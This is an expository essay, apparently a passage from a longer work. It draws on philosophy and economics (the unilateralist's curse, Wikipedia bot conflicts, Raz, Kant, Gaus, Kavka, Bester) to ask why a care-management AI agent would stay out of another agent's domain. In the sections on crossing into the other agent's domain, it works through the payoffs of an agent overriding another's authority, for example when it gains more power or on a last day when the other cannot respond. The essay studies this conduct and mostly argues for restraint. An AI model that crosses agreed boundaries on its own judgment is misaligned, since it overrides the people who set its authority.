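In their model, an act has a true value V*, which is the same for everyone. Each of N agents estimates it with an independent random error d, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V* is negative, an agent gets it right with probability F(−V*), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The probability that at least one agent gets it wrong and acts is then

1 − F(−V*)^N

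If V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50%, and with five it is about 58%. None of the agents is selfish or biased, and their average estimate may be very accurate, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

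Bostrom and colleagues note that a milder form of the unilateralist's curse applies to reversible acts, since agents waste resources undoing mistakes and may end up in a "costly tug-o-war". Vetoes create the opposite problem, because the agent with the lowest estimate of an initiative's value decides whether it goes ahead, and good initiatives fail too often.

As a remedy, they propose a "principle of conformity", which tells agents to become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group no longer acts too often (or, with vetoes, too rarely). They describe several ways to follow it:

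- The agents can share their information and reasoning in the hope of agreeing. This can be slow, and sometimes sharing the information is the very act in dispute, as when scientists disagree about publishing a dangerous discovery.
- Each agent can correct its own estimate by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else thought it a bad idea. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four.
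- The agents can follow a rule about who decides, whatever they privately believe. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

Almost any rule of this last kind would work, even one that lets the tallest agent decide. They suggest deferring to existing laws and customs or holding a majority vote instead, because the height rule would not protect anyone from the tallest agent's own errors and few people would accept it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the next year agreed on guidelines.

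The unilateralist's curse may not do much harm in practice. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. But they add that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that the curse may have made up for excessive deference to authority. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes their concession. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but says institutions often contain the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because the later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters,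 new technologies and poorly regulated areas.

### What knowledge removes from the curse

The agents in the model disagree because they make errors. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), says that all the agents "share a single utility function". If they had full empirical knowledge, they would all know the action's true value, V*, and would act if and only if it was positive, so the curse would not arise.

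Agents with different values still face this problem even when none of them has miscalculated. Suppose that ten agents know every fact about an irreversible act, and that each independently has a 10% chance of having values that favour it. By the same formula as before, the probability that at least one of them favours it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

The remedies also differ in how well they work. Sharing information doesn't help when every agent already has all of it. An agent that discovers it is the keenest of the ten doesn't learn that it has overlooked a fact, though if there are moral facts, being the odd one out may still be a sign that it is weighing the considerations wrongly. A rule about who decides works as well as ever, because it never relied on changing anyone's mind. The act happens 10% of the time if only the tallest agent may act, and about once in 7,000 cases if it takes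 six votes out of ten.

It is harder to say that 65% is too often, because there is no longer a single V* to compare it with, but each agent can judge by its own values. Suppose many such acts come up, each worth +3 to any agent that favours it and −3 to any agent that does not. If every agent is free to act alone, each expects to lose about 1.35 per act, because it gets the few acts it wants along with many more that it does not. If only the tallest agent may act, it expects to gain 0.3 per act and each of the other nine expects to lose 0.24, so even the agents that never get to decide are much better off than when everyone could act.

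A rule that requires everyone's consent has the opposite fault, because it lets the most reluctant agent decide instead of the keenest. If each of ten agents independently has a 10% chance of objecting to an act, at least one will object 65% of the time.

The 65% figure assumes that the agents' values are independent. Ten copies of one model would probably all favour the act or all oppose it, so the probability would stay near 10%. Current AI models resemble each other in many ways, so a realistic figure may lie between 10% and 65%, but no one has measured this for irreversible acts.

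### Wikipedia's bots

The best-known field evidence of benevolent programs undoing each other's work comes from Wikipedia, where bots edit articles automatically. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) covers 13 language editions over the encyclopedia's first ten years and identifies 1,549 bots. It counts reverts, in which one editor restores an earlier version of an article, undoing another's edit. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years.

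Bots make far more edits than people, so total reverts exaggerate the difference between them. According to a table in the preprint *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), reverts of other bots made up 0.2% of bots' edits on the English Wikipedia, whereas reverts of other people made up 7.9% of people's edits. But bots were more likely to revert each other in return, with each having reverted the other at least once in 46% of bot pairs with any reverts, compared with 9% of human pairs. Tsvetkova and colleagues blamed the disagreements on the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate. Most of the disagreements involved links between language editions. Wikipedia moved these links to a central database in 2013, and the researchers believed the conflict had since ended.

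Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that most reverts between Wikipedia bots were conflict. They collected 924,945 of these reverts from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, 561,936 of them in articles. Both were experienced Wikipedia editors, so they read individual cases to find out what the bots were doing, then sorted the rest by the comments that bots leave with their edits.

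About 96% of the reverts in articles came from two kinds of routine maintenance: updating links between languages and repairing "double redirects". When an editor renames an article, older titles that pointed to the previous name take readers through an extra step, so a bot points them directly to the new name. If another editor changes the name back months later, a second bot restores the old pointers. This counts as one bot reverting another, although both bots were doing the same job and only the editors disagreed. Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in under three weeks, removing language links that the central database had made redundant. Wikipedia's editors had approved this in advance.

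In 93.9% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone did not revert the other bot on the same article. This is compatible with the earlier study's 46%, which counted pairs of bots across the whole encyclopedia, so reverts on unrelated pages could count as reciprocal. The later data also include the clean-up of 2013. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4% of the reverts in articles were genuine conflicts, or about 0.5% under stricter criteria. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane later looked at small samples of edits by four busy bots in January 2019 and found malfunctions but no conflict between bots.

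Wikipedia's bots fight much less than the example's fame suggests, but this doesn't show that agents with opposed aims would get along. The bots need approval for a specific task before they may edit articles, and administrators can block any bot that strays from its task. They already work within something like domains, which may be why they seldom clash. Counting reverts also misses obstruction, such as a dispute that stops a bot from being approved.

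A few conflicts between bots were real. Mathbot and FrescoBot spent two and a half years changing the same links back and forth because one wrote them in a longer format and the other shortened them. Their developers did not disagree, and they fixed the problem once somebody noticed it. In 2016, a bug made CyberBot II damage references that AnomieBOT kept repairing, and the two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. Full knowledge of the facts would have prevented both conflicts.

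It might not have prevented a third conflict, which also involved Mathbot. The bot maintained lists of mathematics articles, with links to every relevant page, including redirects and pages that only sort out ambiguous titles. Mathematics editors used these lists to organise their work, but Wikipedia's guidelines discourage links to those two kinds of page, so other bots kept changing them and Mathbot kept restoring them. The editors all understood what the links did but disagreed about whether they belonged in the encyclopedia. After two months and 17,500 words of argument, they agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the encyclopedia's own lists and keep separate lists, with all the links, on the mathematics project's pages.

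## Why an agent would keep out of a domain it thinks is badly run

Suppose A looks after five of the ten residents and B the other five. Only A's residents live under supervision. A knows exactly how B's residents are doing, and by its own value estimate each of them would be 3 points better off with sensors and an overnight carer. A could fit the sensors this afternoon. It needs a reason not to, and the reason can't be that B knows something A has missed.

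### Keeping out in exchange for being left alone

The simplest reason is that B would retaliate. While both agents keep to their own five, each gets 15 points per period. If A takes over B's five while B is still leaving A's alone, A gets 30 for that period. B then stops keeping out, and the two enter the open contest described earlier, where each nets 7.5 per period. By crossing, A therefore gains 15 points once and loses 7.5 in every later period.

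Later points may count for less than present ones. Let δ, the discount factor, be the present value of a point that arrives one period from now. Keeping out forever is worth

15 + 15δ + 15δ² + … = 15/(1 − δ)

and crossing is worth

30 + 7.5δ + 7.5δ² + … = 30 + 7.5δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping out is at least as good when 15 ≥ 30(1 − δ) + 7.5δ. This simplifies to 22.5δ ≥ 15, so δ must be at least 2/3.

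A cares about the residents, and a good year for a resident isn't worth less because it comes later. So A's discount factor would mostly reflect the chance that the arrangement continues, not the impatience a selfish agent might have. With a 2/3 chance of continuing after each period, the arrangement lasts three periods on average, so even a fairly short relationship can be enough to make keeping out worthwhile.

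B's threat is believable because B gets nothing if it doesn't fight. If δ is 0.9, three periods of fighting are enough, because A loses 7.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 18.3 points, which is more than the 15 it gained. Over two periods, A would lose only 12.8.

Full knowledge is a problem here because agents who know every fact also know when they will stop working together. In the last period, A has nothing to lose by crossing into B's domain, and B knows this. B then has no reason to keep out of A's domain in the period before, because A is going to cross anyway. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first.

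The difficulty disappears if B can respond quickly. A "period" in this calculation is how long A can hold all ten residents before B reacts. If B sees the crossing coming and resists at once, A never gets its 30 points. It gets 7.5 instead of 15, even on the last day. Knowing each other's plans helps the agents here only if they can act in time.

Some crossings leave B with no useful response. If A moves B's five residents into supervised flats and sells their homes, A keeps the benefit in every later period. B could then respond only by threatening something else that A cares about.

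Unequal power also weakens the exchange. Suppose each unit of A's effort counts as much as k units of B's. A then nets 30k²/(1 + k)² per period from the contest. When k is 2, A nets 13.3, and the minimum discount factor at which it keeps out rises from 2/3 to 0.9. If k is above about 2.4, A does better in a permanent contest than with five residents, so it would cross however much it cared about the future.

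According to Lister's (2011) review of the philosopher Gerald Gaus's *The Order of Public Reason*, Gaus argues that agents who care only about achieving their ends can't reach a stable system of restraint by instrumental reasoning like this alone, and that solutions for small groups show little promise of working in large ones. He thinks human societies became stable because people evolved into "rule-following punishers", who follow rules unconditionally and punish those who don't. The problem of scale hardly affects A and B, which are only two agents in one building, but it would matter more for thousands of agents that rarely meet twice.

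### Reasons not to act on one's own judgment

Reciprocity gives A a reason to keep out only when A would lose more than it gains by crossing. A stronger reason would be one against making that comparison each time. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called this an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It removes them from the decision rather than outweighing them.

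In one of Raz's examples, Ann has to decide about an investment at the end of an exhausting day. She turns it down without weighing its merits, because she doesn't trust her judgment when she is so tired. In another, Colin has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests in decisions about the boy's education, so he may not consider whether a cheaper school would leave him more money for himself.

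Ann would lose her reason if she had full knowledge and never got tired, but Colin would keep his, because it comes from his promise and not from any doubt about what the cheaper school would save him. If A had promised B to leave B's five residents alone, A could know exactly what sensors would do for them and still have a reason to disregard it. So a fully informed agent can have an exclusionary reason, at least if promises bind it, though A may never have promised anything.

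Raz's theory of authority gives A a reason to keep out that doesn't depend on a promise. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people conform better to the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. This may be because the authority knows more, is less biased, or spares them the effort of deciding, none of which applies to A. But it may also be because acting directly on one's own reasons is self-defeating, or because people need an authority to coordinate them. A is in such a case, since acting on its own judgment about all ten residents leads to a contest worth 7.5, while treating the boundary as binding gets it 15.

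This authority is limited. Cato Unbound's *Arguments vs. Wisdom in Political Philosophy* (2013) names Raz among the philosophers who reject anarchism but do not defend a strong duty to obey the law regardless of what it requires. On his account, the boundary binds A only where following it serves A's reasons better than ignoring it would.

The hard case is an exception that A knows to be harmless. Suppose that on the agents' last day together A could fit one sensor in the home of one of B's residents, too late for B to respond. People have good reason not to look for exceptions like this, because looking takes time and they often deceive themselves. Neither problem applies to A, so Raz's argument seems to leave it free to enter B's domain.

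But B knows A's plans. If A intends to cross into B's domain whenever it can get away with it, B has less reason to stay out of A's domain in the meantime. A would do better as an agent that really ignores such opportunities, provided B can tell. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a disposition of this kind, which he called constrained maximization. An agent with this disposition keeps to a cooperative arrangement with others who are disposed to do the same, even when it would gain by breaking it. According to Lister, Gaus thinks that theories like Gauthier's do better than ordinary instrumental ones but become implausible in doing so.

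Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle shows what is implausible about them. A billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money for the intention, whether or not you drink. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but once you have the money it is hard to find a reason to drink. Similarly, A has an excellent reason to be the kind of agent that keeps out, but on the last day, when B has already kept its side, it is hard to see what reason A has to keep out. A developer could build an agent that never reconsiders, which would solve the practical problem without giving the agent a reason to keep out.

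### Kant on imposing one's own judgment

In both of these arguments, A leaves B's residents alone because A benefits elsewhere. Kant argues instead that A would wrong someone by crossing into B's domain, even if A's judgment were correct.

In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant describes a state of nature, a condition without public law, and supposes that everyone in it is good and cares about acting rightly. He says nobody there is secure, because each still has "its own right to do what seems right and good to it". In *Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant's Argument for Rule by Law*, Koltonski (2021) argues that this insecurity is a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that people who disagree about right can't respect each other as equals while each acts on their own judgment. Each claims a power to bind the other and denies the other the same power. Kantians call this the problem of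 unilateralism.

The philosopher David Enoch has an objection that A would find natural. A wants to fit the sensors because they would be good for the resident, not because A thinks they would be. In Enoch's words, "it's just not about you at all". If so, A gives its own opinion no special weight and treats nobody as an inferior.

Koltonski answers with examples from two games. Chess players can do without a referee because anyone who pays attention can see whether a pawn is in the way. A player who says "you can't take my queen like that" is asking her opponent to recognise something he can see for himself.

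In baseball, by contrast, suppose Astrid judges a pitch to be a ball and Bashir judges it to be a strike, and both have been careful. A strike would end the inning, so the pitch can't count as both. If Bashir plays on as though the inning were over, he demands that Astrid treat the pitch as a strike. He can't base that demand on the rules, because her own careful application of them gives the opposite answer. Even if the pitch really was a strike, his only remaining basis is that he has acted on his judgment, and this gives him an authority over the game that she does not have.

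An umpire lets players separate what the rules imply about a pitch from what the pitch counts as in their game. Astrid may still believe the umpire got it wrong, but she can see what the call was, and Bashir can hold her to it. Koltonski thinks property works similarly. Carlos claims a field because he marked its edges and began to prepare it for planting. Dana denies that this was enough to make the field his. Even if Carlos is right, he can't hold Dana accountable for failing to see that when she has judged as responsibly as he has.

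Full knowledge would seem to end the argument about the pitch, and Koltonski himself traces these disagreements to the limits of human judgment. Arthur Ripstein instead reads Kant as setting human limits aside, and finds the problem in the concepts of right, which do not always settle how they apply to a particular case. Koltonski's argument works on either view. It requires only that the two parties cannot both reach a single answer by judging responsibly, either because no answer exists or because one of them can't get to it. A and B meet this condition, because either there is no correct weight for independence, or there is one and at least one of them has thought carefully and reached a different one.

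An even split also fits Kant's idea of equality, that others may not bind you to more than you can bind them to in return. A and B each have the final say for five of the ten residents.

It is less clear whose equality is at stake. Kant is talking about persons, and the person most affected by a sensor is the resident who lives with it. If A installs the sensor against her wishes, A may wrong her much more than it wrongs B. B may also wrong her by refusing her a sensor she wants. Read strictly, the argument might give each resident authority over her own home and neither agent any. It applies to A and B most easily through their principals. Suppose A works for a daughter and B for a patients' organisation. If A acts in B's domain, it imposes the daughter's judgment on people who have an equal right to their own.

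Kant also concludes that people must leave the state of nature and set up a common authority. This tells A to respect a boundary that such an authority has drawn. It doesn't tell A to respect a line that B has drawn for itself, since drawing that line would be another unilateral act. (Who should do the drawing, and who should settle disputes about it, is a separate problem.)

### Gaus's jurisdictional rights

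Gaus also starts from equality, but he asks which rules everyone could accept. In his theory, a moral rule has authority over people only if each of them has sufficient reason to endorse it, given everything they care about. It is enough that each of them prefers the rule to having no rule on the matter, even if some think another rule would be better.

Without a rule, A and B face an open contest, so each will accept only a rule that gives it at least 7.5 points.

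| Rule | A gets | B gets | Do both prefer it to no rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decides for all ten residents | 30 | 0 | No |
| A decides for eight and B for two | 24 | 6 | No |
| A decides for seven and B for three | 21 | 9 | Yes |
| Each decides for five | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| B decides for all ten residents | 0 | 30 | No |

Any split that leaves each agent with at least three residents passes. A single policy for the whole building fails, because B gets nothing if everybody is supervised and A gets nothing if nobody is.

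Gaus calls rights that divide authority in this way jurisdictional rights. Lister quotes him describing an "individualized sphere of moral authority", within which the holder's judgment about what to do gives other people a moral reason to act. Gaus's examples include private property, privacy and freedom of association. People who disagree about how to live do not need to settle the question if each can decide it within their own sphere. A then has a reason to keep out of B's domain whether or not B is right.

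Gaus admits that this is hard to live with. In *The Range of Justice (or, How to Retrieve Liberal Sectual Tolerance)*, he describes a "mature attitude" that accepts rules far from the ones a person thinks best. He expects such rules to be stable because people endorse them from their own values, so that acting justly is each person's best reply to others who do the same. He asks people to accept practices that fall short of the best, but not oppressive ones. A estimates that B's residents have shorter lives than they could have, but freer ones, which is far from oppression. If B left residents lying on the floor after a fall, Gaus's argument would not require A to keep out.

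However, domains aren't the only arrangement that passes his test. A coin toss that gave all ten residents to the winner would be worth an expected 15 points to each agent, so both would prefer it to a contest. Domains have a practical advantage because they leave each agent with something to lose, while the loser of a coin toss would have every reason to start fighting again.

Richard Arneson, in a reply to Gaus, objects that toleration does not depend on treating all views as equally rational. People tolerate a religion they consider absurd, so they must have some other reason for tolerating it. If Arneson is right, A's reason to keep out should hold whether A thinks B's weights are perfectly reasonable or badly mistaken, so it can't rest on respect for B's reasoning. Gaus gives part of an answer in a later essay, *On Theorizing About Public Reason* (2013), where he holds that truth in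 social morality depends on what some group can endorse. On that view, A can't override the rule by claiming to be right about supervision, because being right would not make A's interference legitimate.

Gaus grounds the whole theory in resentment. He argues that it makes no sense to resent people for breaking a rule they had no sufficient reason to accept. Because human beings can't give up resenting and blaming one another, he concludes that they are committed to rules everyone has reason to accept. Taylor rejects this argument in *Public Justification and the Reactive Attitudes*. A conscientious SS officer might reflect carefully and still find no reason to accept a rule against what he was doing, yet people would surely be right to resent him. Gaus's argument also may not apply directly to A, because a care-management program may not resent anything. It might then bind A only through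 the people it works for, as Kant's seems to.

Jurisdictional rights also require the agents to agree about where one sphere ends, which they may not do even with full knowledge. Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, argues that people disagree morally partly because they sort the world into different categories. In the abortion debate, one side sees a being with a soul and the other sees a clump of cells, and he thinks they would remain deadlocked even if they shared all their values. More science would not help much, because every set of categories ignores some differences and emphasises others. He divides a moral outlook into six elements, including values, categories and ways of predicting what will happen. With ten reasonable positions on each element, a million outlooks would be possible, and 100,000 would remain even if everyone agreed about values.

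If both agents knew all the facts, they would agree about what would happen but might still disagree about which category a decision belongs to. If the boundary gave A control of medical equipment and B control of privacy, each could claim the door sensor. *Diversity and rights* examines this kind of disagreement formally and finds that rights can settle disputes at some degrees of disagreement but not at others. Dividing the building by resident is safer than dividing it by type of decision, because both agents agree about who lives in which flat.

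### Would blameless agents fight at all?

In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, Kavka (1995) argues that even angels would need government, contrary to James Madison's claim that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Kavka's angels have faultless motives but can still disagree about the scope of moral principles, the meaning of moral terms or how a principle applies to a case. Some are compromisers, who will meet halfway to settle a dispute. Others are uncompromisers, who care more about the principle at stake than about agreement and will settle only on their own terms.

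When an uncompromiser meets a compromiser, the uncompromiser gets its way. Kavka assumes that newcomers tend to copy whatever disposition succeeds, so uncompromisers gradually take over and their disputes go unresolved. He doesn't think newcomers are wrong to copy them, because there is no single model of angelic behaviour. A government can break the deadlock because it can punish anyone who goes back on a settlement, so each side can count on getting the part it wanted.

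The payoffs for A and B show the same pattern. An agent that insists on having all ten residents gets 30 points if the other gives way and 7.5 if the other also insists. An agent that gives way to one that insists gets nothing, and two agents that compromise get 15 each. In a single encounter, an agent gets more points by insisting, whatever the other does.

Kavka also considers avengers, who compromise with others until someone takes advantage of them and then never compromise with that person again. He notes that over a very long time, uncompromisers and avengers might take turns dominating a population. The numbers for A and B fit this if agents meet at random, stay paired, and have a discount factor of 0.9. A lone avenger among uncompromisers loses 7.5 points at the start of each pairing and never gets them back. But avengers do better than uncompromisers on average once they make up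 more than an eighth of the population. Restraint can therefore survive without a government once enough agents practise it, although it may never get started.

Several philosophers reply that blameless people would not fight. *Why not anarchism?* defends this position and also attributes it to Jason Brennan, G. A. Cohen, Christopher Freiman and Jacob Levy. Its example is a group of friends on a camping trip who share their food and settle their differences by talking. They need someone with a pointed stick to enforce the rules only after they have begun to behave badly. A short essay, *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, calls Kavka's task "a fine needle to thread". He would have to show that some good people are morally permitted to fight over a disagreement without being required to look for a peaceful procedure, that other good people are permitted to stop them, and that a state is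 the best way to do it.

The ideal anarchists also suggest arbitration. Baseball players and their teams already let a panel of arbitrators settle honest disagreements about pay, and angels could do the same without the threat of force. Kavka had already objected that angels who value something more than agreement and promise-keeping will either refuse to promise to accept the result or break the promise when enough is at stake. If someone forces them to comply, he says, that amounts to a government.

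An agent can refuse to compromise without being a bully, though it seems right that one who tramples over everyone is not morally perfect. A may see every year of life that B's residents lose as a harm to someone it could have protected, and people do not usually admire a guardian who lets a harm continue to avoid a quarrel. Saying that a blameless agent would keep out assumes that it has a decisive reason to, which is the point in dispute, and the reply doesn't provide that reason.

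The appeal to good motives can be strengthened with a reason from Kant or Gaus. A good agent would recognise that B is just as well-meaning and careful as it is, and so would not impose its own judgment on residents in B's charge. This makes the reply much stronger, but the agent's reason for staying out is then its equality with B rather than its good motives. Without that added reason, good motives don't keep A out of B's domain, because A and B clash as a result of each wanting the best for all ten residents.

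The anarchists have a better argument about the remedy. If there are uncompromisers, they will fight over the government too, since whoever controls it wins every dispute. *Why not anarchism?* concludes that the two sides are at best tied, and that a tie should go to anarchy because coercion needs a justification. How much this matters for A and B depends on who enforces the boundary. If the care company can cut off either agent's access to the building, and neither agent can influence the company, they have no enforcer to fight over. If they can lobby the company, they may compete for influence over its managers instead of fighting over the sensors. In either case, A and B need an enforcer only where they can't deter each other, as with an irreversible step or a large difference in power.

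### Whether the holder must also take special care

All these arguments are about A staying out, and they place few requirements on what B does inside its domain. Under their bargain, each agent leaves the other's five people alone. B could keep the bargain and still neglect everyone in its domain, although A would then gain much more by crossing into it and might decide that the bargain was no longer worth keeping. Equality gives B the final say about its five people but doesn't require B to devote itself to them.

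Property works the same way. Neighbours must stay out of a garden even if its owner neglects it. *Property and Sovereignty* (2017) treats an owner's position as content-independent, meaning that others must defer to her whether or not she attends to the reasons she ought to.

Unlike a garden, a resident has a claim to other people's help. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin argued that special responsibilities arise because some people are particularly vulnerable to our actions and choices. A boundary makes B's residents vulnerable to B in this way. Both agents owed them help before the boundary existed, but the boundary stops A from giving it, so if B does nothing, no agent will help them. B therefore takes on the whole of a duty it used to share with A.

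This argument works only if the residents already have a claim to help, since the boundary doesn't give them one. If the problem is that B's residents have nobody else, one could also let A in whenever B neglects them, instead of requiring B to care for them. Excluding A creates a duty for B only while the exclusion stands. Residents with an attentive family or plenty of money also depend on B less than the argument suggests.

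Because B alone decides who may help its residents, it has a duty to see that they get help, either from itself or from someone it lets in. B can ask A to visit on a night when B is busy, for example, and A's crossing into B's domain is then unobjectionable because B has agreed to it.

B's extra responsibility also falls short of the partiality that people expect from parents. Suppose a twelfth resident, who is in neither domain, needs a visit more urgently than any of B's five. A parent might be entitled to put her own child first, but on this argument B isn't entitled to put its five first, since it has extra responsibility for them only because A can't reach them. If A is free to visit the twelfth resident, B may leave her to A. If A is away, she depends on B as much as the five do, and B should visit her first because her need is greater.

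The agents will also disagree about what good care is. B leaves its residents unsupervised because it thinks they live better that way. A may call this neglect, but if A could hold B to A's standard of care, A would regain most of the control the boundary took away. The standard has to be one that both agents accept. For example, both would supervise a very frail resident and help someone who had fallen. If B failed to do either, A could object without asking B to adopt A's values.

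## Who should get which domain

A and B can both accept a split of five residents each, but someone still has to decide which five each one gets. The choice makes no difference while both agents rate having their way at 3 points for every resident, but it matters a lot once they care more about some residents than others. People usually give a decision to whoever knows the case best. A and B both know everything about every case, so they need another criterion.

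### Giving the decision to whoever knows most

In economics, delegation means that a principal with authority over a decision lets an agent make it. In the classical model, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977 and Ball and Gao (2023) summarise, the agent has better information than the principal but biased preferences. The principal must give the agent some discretion to benefit from the agent's information, but the agent will use that discretion partly to pursue its own preferences.

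Suppose a care company has to set a resident's daily hours of supervision. The company's own estimate has a standard deviation of 3 hours around the number it would choose if it knew everything. B knows that number but would set it 2 hours lower. If the company's loss is the square of the error, its average loss is 9 if it decides for itself and 4 if it delegates to B, so it should delegate. If the company knew everything, its loss from deciding for itself would be 0, and even a tiny bias in B would be a reason not to delegate.

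The company could also ask B for advice and then decide, although B would have a reason to slant its answers. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better to hand over control than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. If the principal has no uncertainty, any conflict is too large. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a principal who fixes a set of permitted decisions and lets an informed agent choose among them. A principal who already knew the best decision would permit only that one.

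Newer models also assume that someone lacks information. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, find that a principal can gain by delegating to an agent with a different opinion, because an agent who leans less strongly towards the principal's favourite option gathers more information before choosing. The gain depends on that extra information, so the result is less promising for A and B than it first seems. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the principal does not know how likely the possible situations are. In one extension it is also unsure how biased the agent is, so it plans for the largest possible bias.

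In these models, a principal already holds the decision and considers whether to delegate it. If the care company knew everything and had its own weights for lifespan and independence, the models would give it no reason to let A or B decide anything. The question of who should get which domain arises when nobody has the authority to decide by their own weights.

Better information can outweigh other claims to a domain. Deimen (2023) models two divisions of a company and finds that the better informed one can get authority even though the decision affects its payoff less. When both agents are equally well informed, how much each has at stake matters more.

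### How strongly each agent cares

Suppose that under supervision, residents 1 to 5 would each gain 9.5 points of lifespan and lose 5.5 points of independence, while residents 6 to 10 would each gain 5.5 points of lifespan and lose 9.5 points of independence. With the same weights as before, getting its way is worth 5 points to A for each of the first five residents and 1 point for each of the others. For B, these values are reversed. Each agent still has 30 points at stake in total.

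| Arrangement | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A takes residents 1 to 5 and B takes 6 to 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Each takes half of both groups | 15 | 15 |
| A takes residents 6 to 10 and B takes 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| They fight over each home separately | 17.5 | 17.5 |

(Five residents don't divide evenly, so in the second row a coin toss settles who gets the odd one in each group, and the figures are averages.)

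The last row uses the contest formula from earlier. In resident 1's home, A has 5 points at stake and B has 1, so A wins five times out of six and nets about 3.5 points after subtracting its effort. B nets almost nothing there but does equally well in the homes it cares about most, so both agents would rather fight than divide each group in half. Even if a boundary gives the agents equal numbers of residents, it can be worse for both than no boundary if it ignores how strongly they care.

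The intensity that decides who gets a domain is an estimate of benefit: A's 5 is how much good it thinks supervision would do the resident. Feeling strongly about a resident doesn't make an agent right about her, but both agents think the residents as a group are better off under the first arrangement than under the second, even though they disagree about what is good for each resident.

### The party with the highest stake

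Bester (2005), in *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights*, reaches a similar result for firms. Two agents share a project and can pay each other money. They can't write a contract about the decision itself, because outsiders could not verify it, but they can agree on who makes it. An agent's stake is the difference between its payoff from its own favourite decision and its payoff from the other agent's favourite:

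stake of i = u_i(i's choice) − u_i(j's choice)

When the decision moves from B to A, A gains its stake and B loses its own. The total rises only if A's stake is larger, so the efficient contract gives the decision to the agent with the higher stake. For resident 1, giving A control adds 5 − 1 = 4 points. Applying Bester's rule to one resident at a time produces the first row of the table.

One of Bester's examples has the same numbers, with one decision of each kind. If each agent controls the decision that matters more to the other, both choose what they want and get 1 point each. Both would get 5 if they both gave way, but neither has a reason to do so alone. Swapping the decision rights solves the problem, because each agent then gets 5 by doing what it wants.

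With only two options, such as supervision or no supervision, the agent with the higher stake always chooses the option with the higher total. This can fail with three options. Suppose A rates no supervision at 1, door sensors alone at 3, and sensors plus an overnight carer at 4, while B rates them at 4, 3 and 1. Sensors alone have the highest total, but neither agent would choose them if it controlled the whole decision. Bester's solution is to split the decision in two. A decides whether there will be any supervision, and then B decides which kind. B would choose sensors alone. A foresees this and chooses supervision, because it prefers sensors to nothing. But this divides authority within a single home, where A and B may disagree about whose decision something is.

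Bester's rule also needs the payments if both sides are to accept it. If A valued control of the whole building at 60 points and B valued it at 30, the rule would give A everything and B nothing, though B could expect 3.3 points from a contest. A would have to compensate B somehow, and care-management programs may have no money of their own.

### Van den Steen on open disagreement

The agents in Bester's model want different things, whereas the people in Van den Steen's *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control* (2010) disagree about what will work. They have different priors, so they can disagree openly without either having private information that would persuade the other. Each values control because they think their own decisions are better, and values it more when the disagreement is larger.

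In this model, control over a project's decisions can be held separately from a share of its income. Van den Steen concludes that one person should have all of both. Suppose two partners must choose between two designs, one of which will earn 100 and the other nothing, and each is 80% sure that a different design is the right one. If the first partner has control, she expects the project to earn 80, while the second expects it to earn 20. Half the income is therefore worth 40 to her and 10 to him, so he should sell her his half at a price in between. If they instead start with unequal shares of the income, a partner who owns 70% values control at 0.7 × (80 − 20) = 42, and one who owns 30% values it at 18, so control should go to the larger owner.

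Both partners expect to gain from these trades, but at most one is right about the design. They would agree on it if they knew all the empirical facts.

Part of the argument still holds when the disagreement is about values. A thinks its decisions are better than B's, so it values control, and more so the further apart their weights are. Giving control to the agent that cares more also still makes sense.

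The argument about income does not apply to A and B. The first partner pays more for the second's share because she expects it to earn more, whereas A and B would agree about what any share would earn. They care about how the residents' lives go, and they can't sell that concern to each other. A partner who sells his half can stop worrying about the design, but B will still care about resident 1 after A takes charge of her. So the model gives no reason to put the whole building under one agent. Van den Steen himself says that it may be best for different people to own different projects.

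A better case for putting one resident's care under one agent is that decisions about that care can complement each other. Van den Steen finds that complementary decisions should tend to be made by the same party, while decisions that can substitute for each other should be more spread out. Bester also finds that complementary decisions favour central control. Door sensors do little good at night without a carer to respond to them, so letting A decide about the sensors and B about the carer would be a mistake if their choices are likely to clash.

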